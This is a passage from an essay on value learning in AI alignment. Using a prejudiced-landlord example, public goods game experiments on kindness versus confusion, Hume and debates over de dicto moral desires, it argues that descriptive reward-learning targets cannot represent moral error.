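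Marklund and colleagues showed how much harm this can do in a simulated world with three states. An ordinary state gives no reward, an unpleasant intermediate state gives a reward of −1, and a goal reachable only through the intermediate state gives a large reward. After reaching the goal, the system must spend a long time in the ordinary state before trying again. If the learned reward function gives the intermediate state even a twentieth of the goal's reward, the system may stay there forever and receive a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible result. Here too, the researchers could call the result bad because they had defined the true reward.

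### Is impatience a mistake?

Several of these studies treat impatience as a bias, which requires a standard for how much a person ought to care about the future. The studies assumed such a standard, although real people have no predefined correct discount rate. Hong and colleagues defined a correct discount factor and made their simulated people short-sighted by giving them a lower one. Chan and colleagues also specified a correct rate, and Evans and colleagues treated a person's undiscounted utilities as their real preferences.

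Skalse and Abate describe three ways a hyperbolic discounter might handle a gym membership. A resolute person sticks to the original plan, buys the membership and exercises. A naive person buys it but then goes home without exercising. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it. They note that because the person's preferences change between home and the gym, there is no single clear sense in which one policy is better than another.

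They also proved that knowing exactly how a person discounts is not enough to determine their rewards. To the naive person, buying the membership is worth 1 at home and exercising is worth −1 at the gym. Both actions have the same values for a person who gets a reward of 1 from buying a membership, −1 from exercising, and nothing from the health benefits. With the same β, the two people behave identically, so even a learner with the correct discounting model and unlimited data could not tell them apart.

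The difference matters if a system tries to correct for impatience. Without discounting, the membership, the exercise and the health benefits add up to −1 − 16 + 30 = 13 for the first person, so the system should get that person to exercise. The second person does best by buying the membership and going home. Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that such ambiguity arises in almost any environment when a system discounts differently from the person it learned from. Other choices could still distinguish these two people, since only the first would value the health benefits if they were offered without the exercise.

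Observing more choices does not settle every such case. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available. Perhaps he values smoking, or perhaps he is addicted and in denial about the harm. Both theories could predict his behavior in a wide range of situations. Steinhardt and Evans think that people choose between the theories by drawing on their experience of addiction and their understanding of what others value, and that this would be hard to write down as a formal assumption.

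Impatience can also be a moral error. Suppose mending the dangerous stair costs the landlord 10 units now, and preventing a tenant's injury next year is worth 18. If the landlord counts next year at half value, the repair looks worth only 9, so he leaves the stair alone. A landlord who means to mend it but keeps putting it off makes an execution error. One who sincerely thinks a tenant's injury matters half as much because it will happen next year makes a moral error, if we assume that the date of an injury is morally irrelevant. If the same landlord takes a short holiday now instead of a longer one next year, that may not be an error.

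A hyperbolic model could fit all three cases with the same curve. By treating the discounting as bias, it would leave the injury at its full 18 units in the reward function, and so absorb the second landlord's moral error. But it would also imply that the landlord should wait for the longer holiday. Nothing in the model shows that discounting is wrong in one case and acceptable in the other.

### Why none of these experiments tests moral error

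Researchers could include the prejudiced landlord in a simulation like Shah and colleagues' by writing a reward function with the penalty of 1.75 for being foreign and adding a little noise. A system that recovered the penalty would then get a perfect score. A system that inferred the fair reward would lose 0.75 units every time it chose a better-qualified foreigner, and the researchers would record this as a failure.

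Alternatively, the researchers could write the fair reward and give the simulated landlord a planner that rates foreigners lower. A system that recovered the fair reward would then score well, but the researchers would have defined the prejudice as an execution error. Both simulations produce the same behaviour, and only the researchers' choice of reward function determines which answer counts as correct.

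The experiments show that a system with a good enough model of someone's false beliefs, short-sightedness or poor control of a spacecraft can often recover what that person values. But they use a single reward function for both what the person values and what the system ought to find, so they cannot simulate someone whose values are wrong. Real people bring values that no experimenter wrote, as in laboratory studies of generosity, but then the experimenter has no true reward function to check the results against.

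## Can experiments on people separate their values from their mistakes?

Experiments can partly separate people's values from their mistakes by changing the incentives so that a choice no longer serves a value it might have served before. If people keep making that choice, it was probably a mistake. Economists have used this method for three decades to study why people give money away in laboratory games, and in several experiments they have attributed about half of the giving to confusion. The method can show whether a choice served the chooser's own aims, but not whether those aims were good.

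### The public goods game

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, put students in groups of five and gave each of them 60 tokens per round. Each token a student kept was worth one cent to that student, while each token put into a common fund paid half a cent to all five members. Giving a token therefore cost the giver half a cent and brought the other four two cents between them. Each student earned 60 cents per round if everyone kept all their tokens, and $1.50 if everyone gave them all.

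A player who wants only money should give nothing, whatever the others do, while one who values a cent for another person at more than a quarter of a cent for themselves should give everything. In earlier experiments of this kind, people typically gave about half their tokens at first and 15 to 25 per cent by the tenth round.

When a player in an experiment gives away tokens, the gift could reflect generosity or a selfish player's mistake. Nobody can give less than nothing, so any mistake by a player who means to give nothing results in a gift. A player who chose completely at random would give away half the tokens on average.

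Generous players err in the opposite direction, because someone who means to give all 60 tokens can only err by giving too few. Errors therefore don't necessarily exaggerate how much a whole group cares about others. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared the standard game with a version that gave players limited information, and concluded that confusion does not necessarily inflate estimates of cooperation.

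However, random noise around a selfish reward function cannot explain all of the giving. A selfish player who follows the Boltzmann model gives less than half on average at any positive β, because smaller gifts are more likely than larger ones. Andreoni's players gave between 55 and 60 per cent in each of the first three rounds, so some of them must have valued giving or systematically misunderstood the game.

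### Paying people by rank

To find out which, Andreoni removed the gain from cooperating. In one version of the game, players received cash according to how their earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Players still earned the most by giving nothing, but the five payments always added up to $4, so giving could not make the group richer. Andreoni took any remaining giving as a sign of confusion.

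Telling people their rank might change how they play, so a second version gave players the same rank information but paid them in the usual way. Forty students played each version for ten rounds, and a computer reshuffled the groups every round so nobody could build a reputation.

| Version of the game | Average share of tokens given | Average share of players giving nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 44% | 28% |
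| Usual payment, with information about rank | 23% | 43% |
| Payment by rank | 13% | 75% |

The drop from 23 to 13 per cent comes from the change in payment alone, so Andreoni attributed it to kindness. The drop from 44 to 23 per cent could have either cause, because learning their rank might clear up players' confusion or make them more competitive. Counting the players who gave anything, Andreoni estimated that kindness accounted for between 43 and 67 per cent of cooperation. Counting tokens instead gives a wider range, from about 23 to 72 per cent.

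Andreoni acknowledged that the rule for spotting confusion also counted a clear case of kindness as confusion. One student who was paid by rank gave nothing for the first half of the game and then gave away everything, explaining that he or she wanted to "give others a chance".

### Playing with computers

In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) removed the beneficiaries of giving for some players. Twenty students played in groups of four people, while 32 others each played with three computers. Those 32 knew that their partners were computers whose contributions were fixed in advance. Their giving could not help another person or encourage anyone to give in return.

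Students gave 52.8 per cent of their tokens when playing with people and 28.6 per cent when playing with computers. If confusion was equally common in both groups, it accounts for 54 per cent of the giving among people (28.6/52.8). Over ten rounds, giving fell from 46 to 14 per cent with computers but only from 62 to 51 per cent with people. Houser and Kurzban concluded that declining confusion could explain the entire drop in cooperation.

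The researchers also named other reasons a student might give to a computer, such as wanting to save the experimenter money, wanting to avoid looking greedy, or not believing the instructions. On the other hand, students playing with computers learned what their partners would give before making their own decisions. This may have made the game clearer and led the researchers to underestimate confusion.

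Later experiments made the two conditions more alike. *Can public goods experiments inform policy?* (Cotten, Ferraro and Vossler, 2005) describes one by Ferraro and Vossler, in which 80 students played with people and 80 with computers. Each student in the second group had a "twin" in the first, and the computers copied the choices of the twin's partners. A sealed envelope on the desk contained the computers' choices, so students could check afterwards that nobody had changed them. Giving averaged 32.5 per cent with people and 16.8 per cent with computers, which implies that confusion accounted for 52 per cent of the giving with people. Students were still giving the computers 10 per cent in round 25, so practice did not eliminate the confusion.

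Confusion can also make two groups of people appear to have different values. In a one-round game at Cornell University, women gave more than men on average, both to people ($2.69 against $1.77) and to computers ($2.08 against $0.84). The amounts given to people might suggest that the women cared more about others, but subtracting the amounts given to computers leaves $0.61 for women and $0.93 for men.

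### Estimating altruism and noise together

Another approach fits the values and the mistakes in a single model. Cotten and colleagues describe an experiment by Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in which each person made ten separate decisions about how many of 25 tokens to give. The return to the giver, the return to the others and the size of the group varied from one decision to the next. In outline, the model values a gift at

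own earnings + α × others' earnings + g × tokens given,

where α measures concern for others and g measures pleasure in the act of giving. The Boltzmann formula then turns these values into choices, with a temperature μ. Because the value of one's own earnings is fixed at one unit per cent earned, the model can estimate the temperature separately from the strength of concern for others.

Suppose giving costs 3 cents and brings another person 2 cents in one decision and 12 in another. With the noise parameter μ at 3, a purely selfish person gives 27 per cent of the time in both. Someone who puts a weight of α = 0.25 on the other person's gain gives 30 per cent of the time in the first and 50 per cent in the second. So if people give more when their gifts do others more good, the increase counts as altruism in the model. Goeree, Holt and Laury found clear evidence of both altruism and error.

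Cotten and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23 students playing with people and 30 playing with computers. In the full model, students were willing to give up 15 cents to raise another person's earnings by a dollar, and 16 cents to do the same for a computer. The researchers could not statistically distinguish the two estimates of altruism.

The students playing with computers gave more when the stated return to others was higher, as did those playing with people. Cotten and colleagues think that confused students took the changing numbers as hints about how to earn more. These mistakes followed a pattern, so the temperature could not absorb them and the model counted them as concern for others. The error is the same when a Boltzmann learner infers that a landlord who flinches at foreign names prefers locals, except that the error in the experiment makes people look kinder than they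 are.

### The argument over confusion

In most of these experiments, some people played with humans and others played with computers. In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) had 845 people do both. Each person stated in advance how much they would give for every possible average contribution by their partners. Many people in such experiments give more when their partners do, which researchers usually interpret as a concern for fairness. In this study, 76 per cent did so with people and 69 per cent with computers. Only 7 per cent gave more when their human partners did but gave nothing when playing with computers.

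| Experiment | Given to people | Given to computers | Computers' share of the amount given to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houser and Kurzban | 52.8% | 28.6% | 54% |
| Ferraro and Vossler | 32.5% | 16.8% | 52% |
| Cornell University | $2.14 of $12 | $1.16 of $12 | 54% |
| Cotten and colleagues | 35% | 27% | about 75% |
| Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin | 34% | 30% | 89% |

The 7 per cent figure is a strict measure of fairness because it leaves out fair-minded people who were also confused. But it is hard to see why someone who understood the game would give to a computer out of fairness.

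Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, also tested why giving declines. Some of their 616 participants saw only their own earnings after each round, and their giving fell from 49 to 18 per cent over nine rounds. Others saw only what their group had given, and their giving fell from 47 to 29 per cent. Giving should have fallen further in the second group if the decline came mainly from disappointment with selfish partners. When asked whether the best way to maximise their own earnings depended on what others gave, 72 per cent of participants wrongly answered "yes" or "sometimes". As their motive, 54 per cent said they had wanted to make as much money as possible, and 40 per cent chose fairness or helping the group.

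Other researchers doubt that confusion explains so much. Camerer (2013), in *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality*, argued that evidence from different experiments, cultures and brain studies shows real concern for others. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told about half of their 93 students exactly which choice would earn them most and why. Those students still gave an average of 7.5 of their 20 tokens, compared with 9.1 for the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3.4 tokens or more, so it could have missed a moderate effect of confusion.

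Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, trained participants more thoroughly before they played the games. Participants gave significantly more to people than to computers, and the researchers suggested that those who gave to computers were mainly following social norms. When asked how much to give to earn the most, no more than 4 per cent answered incorrectly.

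Strømland, Koppel and colleagues replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (2024) that 74 per cent of the participants in one of the two studies had failed a different question, even after the training. That question, from Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West's *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), asked whether the best amount to give depends on what others give. Someone who understands the game should get both questions right. Fosgaard and Wengström added in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (2024) that Wang and colleagues had not compared their training with the usual instructions, and that people had still given substantial amounts to computers. Wang and colleagues maintained, in a reply to Strømland and colleagues, that researchers should minimise confusion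 rather than use it to explain cooperation.

This dispute is partly about how well people understand the rules and partly about whether giving to a computer is a mistake at all. Someone who gives because that is what decent people do might knowingly give to a computer out of habit or principle. To count the gift as confusion, researchers have to assume that nobody values giving to a computer. This is a reasonable assumption, but it is a normative one in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and researchers cannot establish it from the choices alone.

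### Generosity as a mistake

People can also make mistakes when they understand the rules perfectly. Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015), in *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications*, scanned the brains of 51 men while each made 180 choices about money for himself and an anonymous partner. Each choice was between $50 for both of them and a proposal that paid one of them more than $50 and the other less. The men chose generously 21 per cent of the time.

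The researchers' model describes each decision as a running total that starts at zero and changes from moment to moment:

new total = old total + w₁(own payment − 50) + w₂(partner's payment − 50) + noise.

The weights w₁ and w₂ measure how much the man cares about each payment. He accepts the proposal if the total reaches the upper barrier and rejects it if the total reaches the lower one. When the barriers are close together, he decides faster but makes more errors, because the noise has less time to average out.

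On average, the fitted weights were 0.006 for a man's own money and 0.001 for his partner's. With those weights, a proposal of $40 for himself and $70 for his partner has a value, relative to $50 each, of −10 × 0.006 + 20 × 0.001 = −0.04, so he should reject it. If he accepts because noise pushes the decision process to the upper barrier, the model counts his generosity as a mistake.

Hutcherson and colleagues used each man's own weights to estimate that 49 per cent of generous choices were mistakes, compared with 10 per cent of selfish ones. The gap arises because most of the men cared more about their own money. Suppose the selfish option is better by a man's own values in 90 choices out of 100, and he picks the worse option a tenth of the time. He then makes 18 generous choices, nine of them by mistake, and 82 selfish choices, one of them by mistake.

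The experiment tested this interpretation by giving each choice a 60 per cent chance of being carried out and a 40 per cent chance of being reversed. Someone who gave money away by mistake should be relieved to see the gift reversed, whereas someone who meant to give it should be disappointed. The researchers looked for these reactions in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region whose activity tracks how much people value an outcome.

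This region's response to having a choice reversed, compared with having it carried out, was more favourable after generous choices than after selfish ones, after accounting for the amounts of money each person received. The difference was also larger in men whose generous choices were more likely to be mistakes according to the model, with a correlation of 0.43.

This is better evidence of error than the choices alone, but relief can have other causes. A man might give because he thinks he ought to, and then be pleased when chance lets him keep the money. His choice to give would have been deliberate, and his relief would show only that giving was a sacrifice.

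If the model is right, its noise term absorbs conduct that many people would call good, as it did with the landlord's ten fair decisions once the reward function contained the prejudice. A system that served one of these men by correcting his mistakes would take back the gifts he had made by accident. If he ought to care more about his partner, those corrections would make his conduct worse. Unlike Huck, who on Arpaly's interpretation deserves credit for protecting Jim, he would deserve none for the accidental gifts, because random noise is not a good reason for acting.

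### What a change in incentives can show

The same methods could help with the landlord. Suppose researchers showed him invented applicants and paid him for picking the one with the better record. Nobody would be moving in, so wanting local tenants would no longer give him a reason to choose locals. If he still picked the local nine times in ten, the name was probably interfering with his judgement. If he now went by the record, he had probably chosen locals before because he wanted local tenants.

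Researchers could also reverse some of a landlord's real decisions at random. A landlord who had rejected a better-qualified applicant on reflex because of a foreign name might be relieved to see that applicant get the flat, while one who wanted local tenants would be disappointed. These tests could help a learner decide whether to attribute the prejudice to the planner or to the reward function, if the money motivated the landlord and his relief reflected his values.

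Suppose the tests showed beyond doubt that he wanted local tenants. His 90 choices would then count as successes, because they got him what he wanted, and neither test would provide evidence that the preference itself was wrong. We could still call it wrong, but only because we stipulated at the start that where an applicant comes from is morally irrelevant.

The public goods game has the same limit. Suppose a player knows that giving a token would cost half a cent and bring the others two cents, but keeps it anyway. This player passes every test of understanding. If people ought to give in such cases, the player is making a moral error that better instructions would not correct.

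## Why can a descriptive target not represent a moral mistake?

A system with a descriptive target cannot represent a moral mistake because it models only what a person does and what the person values. The player who understands the game and keeps the token is acting on their own values, so there is no mismatch between action and values for an error term to explain.

Descriptive targets are common in research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on suitable values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They searched for papers that cited four well-known ones, including two on training with human feedback, which may have raised the share that relies on preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls this approach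 "preferentist" and objects that preferences fail to capture much of what people's values mean to them. But a fuller account of what people value would still be a description, and would leave open whether they are right to value it.

### The argument in steps

Let M be the reward function that gives everything the value it ought to have. In the landlord's case, we stipulated at the start that M assigns 1 unit to a better record and zero to where an applicant comes from. The argument has five steps.

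1. The target is the person's own reward function, R. The system succeeds to the extent that its estimate matches R.
2. Every error term in the model, whether noise or planner bias, measures a gap between R and behaviour.
3. A moral mistake is a gap between R and M.
4. M does not appear in the model. The probability of any set of choices depends only on R, β and the planner.
5. So "R is wrong" is not a hypothesis to which the system can assign a probability, and no data can make it more or less likely.

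If the landlord really values local tenants, a system that recovers his full penalty of 1.75 matches R exactly but is 1.75 units away from M. A designer could use the fitted model to calculate the probability that the landlord's penalty is above zero, and it would be close to 1. If the designer also assumes that any such penalty is wrong, then the landlord's values are almost certainly wrong. But that assumption comes from the designer, and it makes no difference to a system whose target is still R. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, raises a related puzzle about final values, the ones a person or machine holds for their own sake. Judging one final value against another seems to require a further standard, and these models have none beyond R.

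The third step assumes that what is right can differ from what a person values. Someone might instead hold that whatever the landlord values is right for him. M would then equal R by definition, and nothing would be missing from the model. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss views on which moral facts depend on people's attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do. They note that defenders of such views are under pressure to explain how moral progress is possible, and therefore how people can be in moral error. The crude version can't explain this, because a landlord who gave up his prejudice would only have exchanged one correct set of values for another. More careful versions tie what is right to the attitudes people would reach after reflection.

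*Value learning in the absence of ground truth*, an online essay, argues that there may be no fixed set of correct values to find, because the values people rely on change with the situation. For example, leaving a party early is usually fine, but not if it is your sister's bachelorette party. A correct reward function would have to take account of whose party it is, but the example doesn't rule out such a function. If there were no correct values, there would also be no moral error for the noise and bias terms to absorb.

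### A missing quantity and an unidentified one

Choices determine the product βR but not β or R separately. Measuring either one independently would be enough to work out the other, but it would not reveal moral error, because a descriptive model has no term for it.

Suppose a perfectly reliable informant told the system the landlord's true R, β and planner. The system would then know whether the penalty belongs in the reward function or the planner, which it could not have learned from any amount of behaviour. If the penalty belonged in the reward function, the system would have nothing left to learn about its target, but it still would not know whether the penalty was wrong.

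Moving the penalty from the reward function to the planner would get foreigners treated fairly. But if the landlord sincerely wants local tenants, an R that contains only the record no longer describes what he values. Either the designer has made a false claim about him, or R now represents what is right and the target has become normative.

*Learning values, or defining them?*, another online essay, doubts that most methods estimate a "true" R at all. It starts with the question of whether a teapot is orbiting the Sun between the Earth and Mars, which has a definite answer even if nobody ever looks. It contrasts this with the question of who really won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which the referee allowed a goal that Maradona had scored with his hand. Everyone already knows the relevant facts, so the answer depends on what we mean by winning. The essay argues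 that a procedure for learning human values is usually like the football question, because it defines those values as whatever the procedure produces.

If that is correct, the output can't be wrong even about what the person values. Designers would have to ask whether the procedure is a good definition, and they couldn't find out by running it again. The essay adds that even if moral realists are right, nobody yet has a satisfactory definition of the true reward, so it is hard to make a procedure converge on it. This is a good reason not to assume that R will equal M, but M can still serve as a standard, since people can recognise that a particular prejudice is wrong without a complete definition of what is right.

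### Hume on unreasonable passions

David Hume reached a similar conclusion in the eighteenth century about passions, which for him included desires and emotions. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he argued that a passion does not represent anything, any more than being thirsty or over five feet tall does, so it can't be false. A passion counts as unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if the person chooses means that won't achieve the end. Even then, Hume thought, the fault lies in the judgement, not the passion. In his view, someone with no false beliefs who would let the whole world be destroyed to avoid a scratched finger makes no error of reason.

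Hume's example of a correctable desire is a longing for a piece of fruit. He wants it because he thinks it tastes excellent, and the longing stops once somebody convinces him that it doesn't. We can apply the same test to landlords by asking whether they would change their conduct if they knew all the facts, including the effects of their actions.

| What explains the landlord's conduct | Would the facts change it? | Where a descriptive model puts it |
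|---|---|---|
| Believes, wrongly, that foreign tenants cause more damage | Yes | False belief |
| Wants tenants to be safe but buys smoke alarms that don't work | Yes | False belief about means |
| Wants local tenants for their own sake | No | Reward function |
| Knows that a damp flat is making a tenant ill and doesn't care | No | Reward function |

We might call the conduct in all four cases morally bad, but a descriptive model can treat only the first two as mistakes. Real prejudices often mix false beliefs with preferences. Suppose a false belief accounts for 0.55 of the landlord's penalty and a preference for locals accounts for the other 1.2. With β at 2.94, correcting the belief would raise the share of better-qualified foreigners who get the flat from 10% to 36%. The other 1.2 would stay in the reward function, and a system that maximised that function would still pick the local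 every time.

Hume's list of errors is shorter than the one used in IRL. He thought it was not contrary to reason for people to prefer what they admit is the lesser good. On his account, the gym-goer who turns back has made no mistake of reason. A violent passion for comfort has outweighed a calm desire for health, and strength of mind is the habit of acting on the calm passions. A researcher who treats the reversal as an error has to rank one of the person's passions above another. Even the account of execution error therefore goes further than Hume allowed, although its only standard for the person's conduct is still something the person wants.

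Hume thought that a passion could be criticized even if it involved no false beliefs. Later in the *Treatise*, he wrote that actions can be "laudable or blameable" even though they can't be reasonable or unreasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, he based moral distinctions on the approval and disapproval that spectators feel when they consider someone's character or actions, though scholars disagree about exactly what he meant. Spectators may disapprove of the landlord's preference, but a model of the landlord alone does not include their feelings.

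A designer could ask other people to judge the landlord's values, which would give the model a standard he could fall short of. But *Normative assumptions*, an essay on using people's statements to learn their values, objects that having some people label what others say only uses the labelers' biases to assess the speakers' biases. In the Missouri of Twain's childhood, most spectators would have approved of returning Jim to slavery.

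### Four kinds of target

Dale and Saad sort the values designers might aim at into four kinds. Psychological targets are facts about minds, such as what people prefer now or would prefer if fully informed. Procedural targets are the results of a process, such as a referendum. Direct normative targets name a moral standard, such as benefiting all sentient beings or acting in ways that nobody could reasonably reject. Indirect normative targets describe the right values without listing them, such as whatever the true moral theory endorses or whatever a perfectly virtuous person would promote.

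| Kind of target | Mistakes the target allows us to state | Mistakes it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | People act against their preferences | The preferences themselves are wrong |
| Procedural | Officials miscount the votes | The voters choose wrongly |
| Direct normative | People's values conflict with the named standard | The named standard is wrong |
| Indirect normative | People's values, or the designer's own moral views, are wrong | None of those above |

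The first two kinds overlap, because a procedure often works by combining people's preferences. A single word can change which kind a target belongs to. If the target is whatever wins a vote, the result is correct as long as the votes are counted properly. Changing the target to whatever would win a fair vote makes it an indirect normative target, because fairness is a moral notion, and people can then object that the vote was unfair even if the count was right.

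With a direct normative target, a designer can treat the landlord's preference as an error by writing down the fair reward as M. His penalty is then 1.75 units too high. But the designer may have left something out of M, such as that a homeless applicant should perhaps come before one with a slightly better record. A system whose target is the record alone could not represent that omission as a mistake, just as a system whose target is the landlord's values could not represent his prejudice as one.

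An indirect normative target allows for both kinds of mistake, but it gives the system little to learn from, because no dataset records what the true moral theory endorses. Dale and Saad point out that many moral notions are hard to formalise or measure, while social scientists have established ways to measure preferences and engineers have methods for learning them. This helps explain why descriptive targets are popular, though Dale and Saad say that being easier to use does not make a target correct.

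### Imitating human values

In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) object to learning values from people by asking how we get from what people do to what a machine should do. They distinguish mimetic alignment, which copies what people do, say or prefer, from anchored alignment, which ties a machine's behaviour to things valuable for their own sake, such as honesty and fairness. A mimetic machine would be only as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest, apart from familiar exceptions such as lying to a gunman about where his victim is.

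They argue that purely mimetic alignment commits the naturalistic fallacy, which they define as drawing a normative conclusion from premises that contain no normative statement. For example, it does not follow from the fact that few people tell the truth that lying is ethical. They write the rule as

Nc ∧ Gc → Np.

In words, if a conclusion c is normative (Nc) and the premises alone ground it (Gc), then at least one of the premises is normative (Np). The grounding condition excludes inferences like the one from "few people tell the truth" to "either not everyone tells the truth or lying is ethical", which is valid even though the premise gives no support to the second half. Under this rule, no list of the landlord's choices, and no estimate of R or β, can by itself support the conclusion that a system should favour locals.

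The missing premise could be that machines ought to have our values. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker accept that this would complete the argument, but they reject the premise because most people cheat a little, and machines that copied them would do harm. They also consider it self-defeating, because people don't want to have the values they observe in others.

Their examples include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began to repeat racist and misogynistic language after Twitter users sent it abuse. They contrast it with a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. The wheelchair behaved well because the pedestrians did, and on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle people, so its designers made a moral choice when they decided whom it should watch. They also cite a Pennsylvania convention in the 1830s that voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the right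 to vote. A system with the result of that vote as its target would have reproduced the injustice.

Their first reason is weaker against IRL than against plain imitation. Many people who cheat a little disapprove of cheating, and IRL could treat their lapses as execution errors, though it could not do so for someone who sees nothing wrong with cheating. The second reason also needs more support, since someone who would hate to have a neighbour's values may be happy for a machine to share their own. But people distinguish between what they value and what they ought to value, which suggests a better defence of descriptive targets.

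### Wanting to do what is right

Many people want to do the right thing even when they don't know what it is. If the landlord is one of them, his own values refer to M. Suppose he favours locals only because he believes that landlords have a duty to their town. His preference resembles Hume's longing for the fruit, except that the false belief behind it is about what is right. Convincing him that he has no such duty would remove the preference. His moral mistake would be a failure to achieve something he wants, so a descriptive target could represent it, provided the model included what is right and his belief about it.

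This reply depends on what it means to want to do what is right. Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, explains the ambiguity with an example from the philosopher James Dreier about someone called Kalista. In the *de re* sense, Kalista wants to do the particular things that are in fact right, such as keeping a promise or helping a friend, whether or not she thinks of them as right. In the *de dicto* sense, she wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. She could have this desire with no idea, or a terrible idea, of what is right. Carbonell notes that if Kalista thought it right to beat up homeless people, she would want to do that.

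The reply works only if Kalista has the *de dicto* desire. If she values only particular things, they are just items in her reward function. Some of these values may be wrong, but she has no further aim that they frustrate.

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that good people are not driven by a general desire to do what is right. They care directly about honesty, justice, and the welfare of their children and friends. In his view, someone who cares about these things only because they are right has "a fetish or moral vice". He borrowed an example from Bernard Williams about a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. If the man saves his wife only after reflecting that morality permits it, he has had "one thought too many".

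Smith's critics have answered with cases in which the general desire does good. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, describes a woman who has temporarily stopped caring about her husband's feelings and is tempted to have an affair, but refrains because she wants to do what is right. He also describes a father who turns in his murderous son, knowing he will be executed. It would be strange to demand that a good father directly desire to send his son to his death. Carbonell argues that the general and particular desires work together. For example, a man who could reach his drowning wife only by driving his boat through twenty swimming children ought to think again before doing so.

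Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, points out that we don't normally consider it a fetish to want to do whatever is prudent or healthy. Aboodi, in *The wrong time to aim at what's right*, argues that aiming at rightness as such is less virtuous only in some circumstances, such as when emotional attachment to one's spouse would be a better motive.

For a learning system, whether people have the desire matters more than whether it is admirable. The earlier paper *Why Good People Reevaluate Underived Moral Beliefs?* (Aboodi, 2013) gives some reason to think that they do. It discusses Smith's own example of a libertarian voter whose friend convinces him that his most basic political values are mistaken. To reconsider those values seriously, the voter must want something other than the values themselves. The natural explanation is that he wants to get morality right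 and to vote accordingly. This argument concerns what best explains the behaviour of reflective people, and it does not show how many people are reflective in this way.

Even among people who want to do right, how much they care about it makes a difference. Suppose two landlords both believe that it is right to favour locals. In the mixed cases, the first has a personal preference for locals worth 0.75 units and a desire to do right worth 1 unit. For the second, these are worth 1.55 and 0.2. The total penalty is 1.75 for each landlord, so with β at 2.94 each gives a better-qualified foreigner the flat 10 times in 100.

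Now suppose both landlords become convinced that they ought to go by the record. For the first, the foreigner is ahead by 1 − 0.75 + 1 = 1.25 units and gets the flat about 98 times in 100. For the second, the foreigner is still behind, at 1 − 1.55 + 0.2 = −0.35, and gets it about 26 times in 100. A system that maximised the second landlord's values would turn the foreigner away every time, even if it assigned probability 1 to this being wrong. His target includes what is right, but only with the small weight he gives it. Some people, as Dale and Saad remark, are sadists or sociopaths, and the target of a landlord who gave no weight to what is right would not include it at all.

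A second difficulty is that wanting to do what is right differs from wanting to do what one believes is right. Lillehammer shows that Smith's argument switches between the two. A system serving Huck Finn's desire to do what he believes is right would hand Jim over to the slave hunters, while one serving a desire to do what is in fact right would help him protect Jim. Ordinary choices rarely show which desire a person has, since people can act only on the beliefs they have. Aboodi's reflective voter provides better evidence, because someone who only wanted to follow his present beliefs would have no reason to check them.

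Suppose we establish that someone wants to do what is in fact right. The system then has to find out what is right, and the person's reward function doesn't contain the answer. The psychological target has become an indirect normative one, with the same shortage of data. *Value learning for moral essentialists*, an online essay, suggests that a system could learn the intuitions and dispositions behind people's moral judgements instead of a list of their rules. In the 1700s, such a system might have become an abolitionist. It might equally have defended slavery, as many people with ordinary human dispositions did at the time. To count the first outcome as a success and the second as a failure, we need a standard that the dispositions don't supply.

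### Should designers overrule the people they serve?

Someone could accept all of this and still defend a descriptive target by arguing that designers should not correct their users' morals. People disagree about what is right, and a company that built its own answer into a widely used product would impose it on everyone who disagreed. Its answer might also be worse than theirs. If Twain's neighbours had written down M, they would have included a reward for returning Jim to slavery, whereas a system that learned from Huck's behaviour might have picked up his concern for Jim.

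The defence is convincing when a decision affects only the user. Dale and Saad say there may be nothing wrong with giving people personal assistants that follow their preferences, as long as the assistants can't significantly affect anyone else. They think a system that could shape humanity's whole future should not depend on one person's whims. For cases between these extremes, they suggest combining the preferences of those with a stake in the decision.

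Choosing a tenant lies between the extremes, because much of the harm from the landlord's preference falls on the applicants he turns away. A designer who wants to respect the people a system serves must first decide whether they include the applicants. Excluding them means deciding that their wishes don't count. If they are included, somebody has to decide how to weigh an applicant's wish for a home against the landlord's wish for a local tenant. The designer can't answer either question from the landlord's reward function, even if it is known exactly.

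The defence also does not imply that the landlord is right. A lawyer can serve a client faithfully while thinking the client's aims are bad, and a designer could do the same for the landlord. The designer would then be using the noise and bias terms as researchers intended. The designer could also forbid the system to discriminate, perhaps to comply with the law. That rule would protect foreign applicants by restricting what the system does with R, but the landlord's preference would still not count as an error in the model.

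## Does counting only reflective values bring moral error back?

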